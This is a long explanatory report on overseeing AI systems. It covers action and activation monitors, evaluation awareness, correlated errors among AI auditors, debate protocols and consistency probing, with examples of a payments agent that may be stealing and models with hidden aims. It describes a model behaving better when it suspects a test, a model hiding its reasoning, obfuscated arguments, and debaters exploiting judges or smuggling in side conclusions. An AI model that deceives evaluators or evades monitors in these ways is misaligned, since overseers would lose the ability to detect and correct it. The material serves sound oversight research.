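A model's written reasoning may also leave out the important part. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding means that the models are hiding anything. People who get good at arithmetic also stop writing out the steps, which leaves whoever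 marks their work with less to check.

That leaves the activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. The simplest tool for reading them is a *probe*, a small classifier that learns from examples to recognise one pattern in them. Developers have begun to use probes on live systems. More ambitious tools turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

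This training does not reward a description for meaning what a human reader takes it to mean, and the researchers used other methods to check the findings they present. The description also comes from a language model, so it is one more AI report, though it is more directly linked to the agent's internal state than the agent's own account is. Anthropic's interpretability team uses tools that put internal activity into words to inform monitors in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

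In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* judged that existing techniques largely worked for the AI systems of the time but relied on properties that might not last. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on tests of unreleased models, that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

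For the finance director, this means that an error rate always depends on both the monitor and the agent it watches. If the company moves its payments agent to a newer model that writes down less of its reasoning, the monitor may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. The vendor's old test results would then describe how the monitor performed with a different model.

### Why measured error rates may not hold in live use

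In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call monitors the main oversight of the agents that AI developers use internally, and note that developers often build these monitors from their own models.

False alarms are fairly easy to count, because honest sessions are plentiful. To count misses, staff need sessions in which an agent misbehaved, and a company may have only a handful. Suppose investigators have confirmed five thefts and the monitor caught all five. A monitor that misses 45 per cent of thefts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all five (0.55⁵). The five may also be a biased sample, since the company may have discovered them only because the monitor raised an alarm.

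Developers therefore test monitors on invented misconduct, and the result depends heavily on which cases they invent. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of cases, depending on the set.

This range of miss rates matters far more for clearances than for alarms. Suppose the monitor flags 0.1 per cent of honest sessions, as before. If it misses 0.2 per cent of thefts, it is about 500 times as likely to stay silent in an honest session as during a theft. If it misses 23 per cent, it is only about 4 times as likely. An alarm is 998 times as likely during a theft as in an honest session at the lower miss rate, and still 770 times as likely at the higher one. AISI says that showing invented cases represent real misconduct is an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the director should ask the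 vendor for results on several sets of cases and plan around the worst result.

*Evaluation awareness* is a bigger problem for the release board than for the finance director. Staff can test the payments monitor on finished logs, but an AI auditor has to examine a working model, which may recognise the audit and behave better than usual. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

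A model that suspects it is being tested may behave just as well when it doesn't. Testers would like to check by comparing its conduct in the two situations, but the other 4 per cent of cases gives them very little to compare. The written reasoning can also understate the problem, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated without saying so. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

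The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether staged temptations are meaningful evidence. The tests are probably still worth running for the failures they uncover. A model might misbehave in a test only because it thinks nothing is real, but that isn't very reassuring, because Mythos 5 mistook a real person for part of an exercise. Good behaviour in a staged test is much weaker evidence than misbehaviour, especially if the model suspected it was being tested.

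monika_j and Hobbhahn propose putting independent evaluators inside AI companies to test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of the company's agents. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Outsiders have less reason to want a flattering result, but they face the same shortage of real cases.

### Verdicts that look checkable but aren't

An overseer could avoid some of these problems by using ordinary code to check whatever it can and keeping the AI monitor for the rest. Code can compare dates to see whether a company has kept its logs for 24 months, but it can't decide whether a disclosure to a customer is "adequate". Somebody has to sort the rules into these two kinds, and an agent may face thousands of rules, so the overseer may be tempted to have a model do the sorting.

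In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) collected 832 conditions from six sets of rules and tasks, and asked four models from three companies whether a fixed procedure could settle each one without interpretation. The models agreed almost perfectly on deliberately clear cases, but they often disagreed on conditions from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance. These disagreements were not due to some models always being more cautious than others.

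On the rules of a working credit agent, the models mostly erred in the same direction. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o misclassified 71 per cent as ones that code could settle, Claude Sonnet 62 per cent, Llama 46 per cent and Claude Opus 29 per cent. A more recent reasoning model, which Rhodes added later, did worst, at 92 per cent. These percentages are rough because they come from a single agent, but all the models made this mistake at a higher rate here than on the legal texts.

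One of the rules forbids the agent to record that a customer has consented unless the customer has explicitly done so. The agent itself fills in the consent field in the database, so code that reads that field can check only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented.

Rhodes first tried to catch such mistakes by having a model write code for each condition and accepting the code if its answers matched those of a reference model. The accepted code kept matching the reference model on new cases, but the check did not reliably select conditions that code could settle, because the reference model was prone to the same mistakes.

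He then tried a stricter gate that didn't rely on any model's judgment of the condition. To pass, the code had to read records that the agent can't write, change its answer when those records changed, and keep the same answer when they were only reworded. All four models had wrongly passed seven conditions, and this gate rejected five of them. It also roughly halved the share of the work that code could take over.

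In the payments case, the monitor may report "the account is not on the approved list" and "the payment does not fit the supplier's usual business" in the same format and with the same stated confidence. The first is a lookup, provided that the agent can't edit the list, while the second is the monitor's opinion. The company should sort its rules into these two kinds by hand before the agent starts work and have every alarm show which kind of rule it concerns.

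### What a second auditor adds

A release board can use a second AI auditor in case the first is wrong. Suppose each wrongly clears 5 per cent of bad models. If their errors are independent, they will both clear the same 0.25 per cent of bad models (0.05 × 0.05).

This is far too optimistic if the auditors tend to miss the same models. Their *error correlation*, written ρ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. When each auditor misses a fraction p of bad models, the definition of correlation gives:

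chance that both clear a bad model = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two auditors each err with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both err is p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the probability for independent errors, and the second is the excess from shared ones. With p at 5 per cent and ρ at 0.6, the terms are 0.25 and 2.85 per cent, which add up to 3.1 per cent, more than twelve times the independent figure. If ρ is 1, the formula reduces to p, and the second auditor adds nothing.

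The board initially put the risk that the model had a hidden aim at 10 per cent, and the first clearance lowered this to about 0.6 per cent. An independent second clearance would lower it to 0.03 per cent. If the two monitors' verdicts have a correlation of 0.6, both among models with a hidden aim and among those without one, the second clearance lowers the risk only to about 0.4 per cent.

Correlated errors matter even more when monitors raise alarms. The payments monitor catches 90 per cent of thefts and flags 0.1 per cent of honest sessions, and after it raises an alarm, the chance of theft is 8 per cent. Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates also raises an alarm. If the two err independently, the chance of theft rises to 99 per cent, which would justify scrapping the agent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it rises only to 13 per cent.

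The board can estimate how correlated the two auditors' errors are by giving both the same 100 models with planted aims. If each auditor misses five and their errors are independent, they will probably share no misses. Three or more shared misses would happen by chance in only about one in 1,700 tests. As with a single auditor, the test covers only the kinds of hidden aim that people have thought to plant.

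### Separately made systems that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

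Knight and Leveson took 27 versions of a program that had each passed 200 tests and ran them on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight failed at once. Some of the programmers had made equivalent mistakes without any contact, apparently because parts of the problem were harder than others. Having several versions could still help, but multiplying their failure rates would not show how much.

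Language models have more in common than those students did, since they may share training text and training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random picks would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often when wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

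The figure of 0.6 in the auditor example comes from a study of models that judge other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two answers was better. On one set of questions, each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a second set, about safety, the correlation was 0.60. Judging answers differs from looking for hidden aims, so two auditors' errors could be more or less correlated than this.

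Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges it is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three strong judges, with ρ at 0.56, are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind soon adds little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 1.8 here. The formula describes how precise the judges' average is but doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

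Using models from different companies made surprisingly little difference. In the same experiment, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small, much weaker one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But a more independent group can still be less accurate. On the first set of questions, the majority decision was right 91.5 per cent of the time for a mixed group of eleven strong and weak judges, and 93.3 per cent for the three strong judges from different companies.

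Other recent studies have also found that models share errors, although they use different scales. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

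At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of those questions. Some of these correct answers will have been lucky guesses, and an overseer cannot learn from a vote which model to believe. But the figure suggests that disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If four auditors clear a model and a fifth objects, the board should investigate the objection instead of outvoting it.

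Some of these correlations may be too high because some of the official answers are wrong. When that happens, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the models seem to share an error. If judges made independent mistakes on about 5 per cent of questions and 3 per cent of the official answers were wrong, their measured correlation would be about 0.3 even though their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to a tenth of their answers and found little change, but they tested weaker judges, which made many more mistakes of their own. Wrong official answers may therefore explain part of the 0.56, though they would have to be quite common to explain all of it.

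Researchers can sometimes find shared errors without knowing the correct answers. If two auditors both call a model safe, but both call it unsafe when the question is reversed, each must be wrong at least once. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts these shared contradictions to set a lower bound on shared error. The count can't show that shared error is small, because models that make the same mistake consistently don't contradict themselves.

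### Five missiles and one satellite

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning centre near Moscow received a satellite report that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Four more reports followed within minutes. The satellites detected launches by the heat of rocket engines, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

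He told them it was a false alarm. The system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and he thought a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Ground radar hadn't detected any missiles, but that meant little because it could not yet have seen them. Minutes later, the radar still showed nothing. Investigators eventually blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

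Sunlight had caused all five reports, so it would have been a mistake to treat them as much stronger evidence than one. An overseer who counts five alarms from the same monitor as five pieces of evidence makes the same mistake.

The United States looks for confirmation of a missile attack from two kinds of sensor that depend on different physics, an approach military planners call dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars detect objects in flight. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. Infrared satellites can expose that kind of mistake because the moon doesn't give off the heat of a rocket launch. Radar can also show when a satellite has mistaken sunlit clouds for a launch, since clouds don't look like warheads on radar.

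The two kinds of evidence must also reach the decision-maker separately. On November 9, 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and its screens showed hundreds of incoming missiles. Officers contacted the satellite and radar operators directly and learned that none of them had seen anything. The sensors were working, but anyone who looked only at the screens could not see their readings. A dashboard that combines several monitors into one score also hides the individual results.

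Checking a satellite's missile warning against radar takes minutes, and a leader who fears losing the ability to respond may have only minutes to decide. Nuclear warning is an unusually hard case because there may be no harmless way to wait, whereas the finance director can pause the agent until the bank replies.

### What counts as a different kind of source

The equivalent of radar for an AI report has to be something that would still give the right answer if the report were wrong. A second monitor from a different company isn't enough, as the correlations between providers show, and even a different type of AI system may not be. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two made correlated errors. Its results don't show whether the cause was their training, how both read the instructions, or disagreements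 among the human raters who supplied the answers.

It is more useful to list the ways the first report could be wrong and ask what the second source would show in each case.

| What may be wrong with the first report | A second source that would probably repeat the error | A second source that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote a false entry in its log | Another monitor that reads the log | The bank's own records |
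| The monitor mistakes an unusual but honest payment for theft | A monitor from another vendor | A clerk who telephones the supplier |
| The instructions define "diverting" too broadly | Any monitor with the same instructions | An accountant who has seen neither the instructions nor the alarm |
| The new model recognised the audit and behaved well | Another auditor that sets similar tests | Records of the model's conduct in limited real use |

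Every source in the last column is open to some kind of error. The bank's records, for instance, don't show what the agent intended. To investigate that, the director could add the rerun on an altered log, or a probe that somebody has tested on agents known to be stealing. It is better to pair an action monitor with a monitor that reads activations than with a second action monitor, because the activation monitor uses different evidence. But if the tool that interprets the activations started as a copy of the agent's model, it may share some of the agent's blind spots, so somebody should still measure how often the two monitors fail together.

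The review panel's rerun of the deletion is also a different kind of source, because it doesn't depend on the model's account of its motives.

The release board has the hardest task, since there are no independent records of a model's aims. It could have people search the training data for anything that would have rewarded the suspected aim, read the model's internal activity during ordinary work, and let a small group use the model on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. A well-hidden aim might escape all three checks, but not always for the same reason. The board would probably learn more from any one of them than from a second AI audit that cost the same.

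## Debate and repeated probing as substitutes for cross-examination

A second AI auditor adds little if it tends to miss the same things as the first. The release board could instead reward it for finding mistakes in the first auditor's report, much as a cross-examiner looks for mistakes in testimony. This is the idea behind *debate*, in which AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

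### How debate is meant to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether that holds in a given setting.

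"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller sees one line of argument rather than a full list of reasons for and against each place, but that line is informative if each side chose the best reply available.

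The same method can trace a false total to a single false item. Suppose a system reports how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is wrong and the two new totals add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The judge then splits that half the same way. After about 20 halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

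Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a simple neural network judged pictures of handwritten digits after seeing only six pixels of each. With random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. That figure fell to 74.4 per cent if the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't falsify them, and few real disputes have that safeguard.

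### Checking one step of a long argument

The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With real systems, a liar might find it cheap to construct a false argument that an honest opponent could refute only at enormous cost. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a version in which the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with no limits. In its simplest form:

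1. The first system works through the problem and writes down every step.
2. The second system names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is wrong, the first system loses, and otherwise the second does.

In the case of the payments alarm, the monitor might write that a payment went to a certain account, that this account is not on the approved list, that the supplier had not announced a change of bank, and that the agent had mentioned the account beforehand in its written reasoning. A second system challenges the third claim and points to an email from the supplier. The finance director can then phone the supplier to ask whether the email is genuine, instead of reading the whole log.

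Debate researchers use "cross-examination" in a narrower sense than lawyers do, to mean questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that in tests with human debaters, the dishonest side would make a vague statement early on and later choose whichever meaning suited it. The proposed remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. Because the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, it must either commit to one meaning or risk contradicting the other copies. This method, which lawyers can't use on human witnesses, deals with ambiguity, one of the weaknesses that ordinary cross-examination exposes, and makes some lies harder to maintain.

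Many steps depend on human judgement, and people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the first system state how likely a human judge would be to agree with each step. In their example, a system reviewing research on caffeine and learning excludes a study as clearly flawed and estimates a 75 per cent chance that a human rater would agree. If the second system objects, raters review only that study, and the first system wins if close to 75 per cent of them agree.

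Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest first system with a true claim wins at least 60 per cent of such debates, whatever its opponent does. If the claim is false, the first system wins at most 40 per cent against an honest opponent. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap. The main attraction is that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But even for a very stable argument, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The protocol's constants are probably much larger than necessary, and a real debate would have to use far fewer ratings, with a weaker guarantee.

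They also proved a version of this theorem in Lean, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics. If a real debate fails, the more likely reason is that it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

One assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in individual judgements must not add up to a large change in the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step is 99.9 per cent likely to hold, the argument holds about 90 per cent of the time. At 99.8 per cent per step, that drops to about 82 per cent, though nobody could reliably notice the difference in any one step. The number of ratings needed rises steeply for arguments like this.

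The judge must also be able to settle the disputed step. In the theory, the right answer to a step that calls for judgement is whatever human judges would say, so the debate reaches the wrong verdict if they are consistently wrong about that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do about judges who make systematic mistakes.

Finally, debate depends on the second system to object, because once the systems are in use, no person judges anything and the company trusts the first system's answer unless the second finds fault with it. If both share a blind spot, as models often do, the faulty step goes unchallenged. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols for similar problems in which only one system tries to convince the judge, which would at least remove the dependence on an honest opponent.

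### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The three-step protocol requires the first system to write out its whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be impossibly long even when the system's own reasoning is short. Researchers would therefore like the debaters to write out only the disputed parts, splitting a large claim into smaller ones as they go, as with the prime numbers. Barnes and Christiano found a serious problem with this approach.

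An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to show where. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a code-breaking challenge, is an example. Quick tests show that it isn't prime but don't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater couldn't reliably tell which without being able to factor RSA-2048.

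Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. More worryingly, they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The dishonest side repeatedly makes plausible claims that would help its case, each with roughly an even chance of being false. This produces a long argument with a few errors that neither side can locate. To the judge, it looks much like a long, correct argument facing an opponent who insists there must be a mistake somewhere. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 20 steps at random finds it only 2 per cent of the time.

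In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by giving the opponent an easier task. The prover still splits its claim into smaller ones, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to give each a probability, not find the false one. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA example, the estimator could give both claims a low probability. The prover can't show that either probability is too low without knowing something about the factors, so the argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw.

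They prove that an estimator can do this with about as much computation as the prover uses. But an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by slightly lowering the probabilities it assigns to many of the argument's claims. To win, an honest prover needs an argument that doesn't depend on small differences in those probabilities. For example, an alarm supported by five separate signs of theft, any three of which would be enough, could survive, while one that needs twenty doubtful steps to be right might lose even if the theft is real. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of this condition after three researchers, who then became co-authors, found that the main theorem was wrong as first stated.

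The protocol is said to err on the side of safety because it rejects a claim that has no stable argument. That is true only if the prover is arguing that something is safe. If the payments monitor has to prove that the agent is stealing, rejecting its argument lets an agent that may be stealing keep running. The finance director should make a system argue that the payments are legitimate, and pause the agent if that argument fails.

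### Experiments with people and models as judges

Theorems about ideal debaters can't show how people respond to real ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested members of the public on 100 pairs of statements about little-known technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One statement in each pair was true. Participants chose the one they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended its assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited participants so that about half had correct general beliefs about the topic and about half had incorrect ones.

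Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change, but they became more confident.

The improvement after debate is encouraging but smaller than it looks. The study's 507 human judgements cover five experiments, and the percentages for the main one are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. They started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, and with a group that small, the 57.6 per cent they reached after the debate isn't clearly better than guessing. If a judge were right 57.6 per cent of the time whichever answer was true, the verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. A verdict of theft would then raise the chance of theft after the payments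 alarm from 8 to about 11 per cent.

Confident verdicts were more accurate. Among people who had read a debate and rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74 per cent were right. Combining several people's votes, with more weight given to confident ones, produced an accuracy of 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

When AI models did the judging, accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 (a drop that could be chance) and from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent for the small model Gemma 3 4B. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger models probably already knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to gain.

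*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used tasks where the judge could check what it read. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic that had not been assigned a side said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The paper compared this with a version in which the first model defended its solution without a critic.

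Adding the critic raised scores in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two combinations.

In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic, often just summarising the objection. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but an overseer can measure both conditions before relying on a debate. Overseers may also save money by leaving out replies between the two sides, which added nothing to the critic's opening statement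 in this experiment.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that competition is part of the problem because it rewards persuasion. They gave expert-level exam questions to two strong models and kept those on which the models disagreed and one was right. In ordinary debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the cooperative method, the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could change its answer. A weaker model judging the result was right 62.1 per cent of the time with the cooperative method and 49.2 per cent with debate. Guessing between the two answers would score 50 per cent on average.

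| Experiment | Judge | Did the systems have to defend a fixed answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | People | Yes | 41.3% right before the debate, 57.6% after |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | Yes | Better for some models, worse for others |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI models | No | Better than one-sided argument in three of five combinations |
| Jiang and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Only in ordinary debate | 62.1% with cooperation, 49.2% with debate |

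The judge seems to gain when the critic knows something useful and the judge can check it, which makes these results less contradictory than they look. A critic of a computer program might offer an input that makes it fail, which the judge can work through. With a claim about the history of mirror life, the reader can only compare it with the other side's denial. An expert-level exam question may be too hard for a weak judge even after the debaters have narrowed it down.

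The cooperative method is the least suitable substitute for cross-examination, despite its good score. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are broadly honest, but an overseer doesn't know whether they are. Once the two models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer and so has little effect on the result. If the models agree on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap", nothing in the procedure exposes the error. For example, if two auditors persuaded each other to clear a dangerous model, the audit would appear to have succeeded.

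Forcing one side to object has the opposite drawback, because the judge has to hear persuasive arguments for a position that the system may assess as false. But it ensures that one side challenges the report. For the payments alarm, that is probably worth the drawback, since the director can check most objections with a phone call.

The theory is about systems trained to win debates, but neither Carro nor Elasky trained the systems that way. Carro and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that did. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In the other, accuracy on mathematics problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

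### What else the judge comes to believe

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debate can reach the right verdict and still let a debater serve its own purposes, because the debater can usually choose among many true arguments that would win. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe using evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody challenges that suggestion because the debate is only about whether the bridge is unsafe.

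In the Brown-Cohen protocol for human judgements, a debater can provably give the judge information about an issue that is not under debate. The first system has to state a probability at each step, and the protocol tolerates small errors, so the system can shift every figure slightly in one direction with little effect on its chance of winning. Each shift conveys almost nothing, but over a long enough debate the shifts can convey a good deal about the side issue. The theorem measures how much information the judge receives about that issue, not whether the judge notices it or draws a false conclusion. This is slow in the mathematical model, but a debater using ordinary language could probably do much more in one paragraph, just by choosing what to mention.

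As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a run of steps together. Honest errors tend to cancel out over the run, which makes a steady bias easier to detect. Over 100 steps, the opponent can detect a bias about a tenth as large as it could in a single step. However, the judge has to do more checking, and the method catches only biases that stay in the same direction.

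The monitor may prove to the finance director that the agent paid the wrong account, using records that also make one accounts clerk look careless. The verdict on the agent may be correct, but nobody has tested whether the clerk was careless. Before the debate starts, the director should write down the question it is meant to settle, and treat anything else learned from it as a lead to investigate separately.

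### Asking one system many versions of the same question

An overseer without a second system can still probe the first one. The method of Vardi and Sedoc, who tested how long a model's recommendation survives as the question changes, works as a certificate with fixed rules. They call the support for a recommendation its "warrant". The staff put the original question to the model once more and then run four groups of tests:

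| Test | What the staff change | What a changed answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing (ten more tries) | No warrant |
| Rewording | The wording or the order of the options | No warrant |
| Narrower cases | They add a detail to the situation | Conditional warrant |
| Broader or related cases | They move to a wider or similar situation | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that never changes gets "strong warrant". An early failure outweighs any later success, so a model that gives different answers to the identical question gets no warrant, however well it does on the rest.

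Suppose the director asks the payments monitor whether to pause the agent tonight or let it run, and it recommends a pause. It gives the same answer in all ten repetitions. Its answers stay consistent when the staff swap the two options and when they ask which would be *worse*. The staff then try eight narrower cases. The monitor still recommends a pause if the payments are small or the supplier is new, but not if the supplier has confirmed the new account by telephone. The recommendation therefore has conditional warrant. Knowing the condition is more useful to the director than the label, because one call can establish whether the condition is met.

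Asking the monitor how sure it was would have been a poor substitute for questioning it repeatedly. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one. Two of the models said they were 100 per cent confident, but changed their answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Another model, asked whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, was only 45 per cent confident in its choice but kept to it in every test.

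The certificate measures consistency, not truth. A broken monitor that recommends a pause whatever it reads would pass all four groups of tests and earn the highest category. Recommendations with stronger certificates also tended to be on questions where people agreed, but people can agree on a wrong answer.

The number of tests is also limited, and eight narrower cases may leave out the one that would have changed the answer. Such gaps can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is. Switching between two options is reasonable if they are almost equally good, so a changed answer isn't always a fault in the model.

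The director should also rerun the monitor on a log with the suspicious payments replaced by ordinary ones, because a monitor like the broken one would still recommend a pause.

### Which reports these methods can test

Irving and colleagues observe that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debate works only if the judge can eventually look at something that shows who is right, and probing works only if staff can change a fact and see whether the AI's answer changes accordingly.

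The payments alarm mostly meets these conditions. Debaters can reduce it to particular transfers, dates and emails, and the staff can alter the log. Whether the agent acted deliberately is harder to settle, though the two sides may find something to argue about in its written reasoning.

The model that deleted records said it had misread an ambiguous instruction, and the review panel can test only part of that excuse. Two systems could debate whether the instruction was ambiguous, because the panel can read it. Debate is less useful for deciding whether the model really misread it, because neither side can point to a line in the log that settles the question. Repeated questioning would show only that the model keeps giving the same excuse, so the panel still needs to rerun the task.

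When an AI auditor checks a new model for hidden aims, its alarms are easier to test than its clearances. If it reports a hidden aim, it can try to produce an example, such as a prompt that makes the model work against its user. The release board can then run that prompt, which may take no more than an afternoon. The model's defender may reply that the behaviour has an innocent cause, and the defender and the auditor can argue about that with the result in front of them.

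Clearing a model of hidden aims means making a claim about everything it might ever do. To defend that claim in the Brown-Cohen protocol, an auditor would need a step-by-step argument that no hidden aim exists, which humans could check at every step, and nobody knows how to write one. The opponent might know that something is wrong but be unable to say where, because the one situation that triggers the aim could be as hard to find as a factor of RSA-2048. If the opponent finds nothing, that is evidence for the clearance only to the extent that the opponent would have found a hidden aim if one existed, and tests with planted aims can only partly show whether it would have.

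Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve this problem, though its errors are safer. If the estimator doubted each part of the auditor's argument for clearing the model, the board would hold the model back. With present knowledge, the board would probably hold back a harmless model too, since the auditor has no better argument for clearing that one.

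## Three rules for decisive AI reports, compared on the same cases

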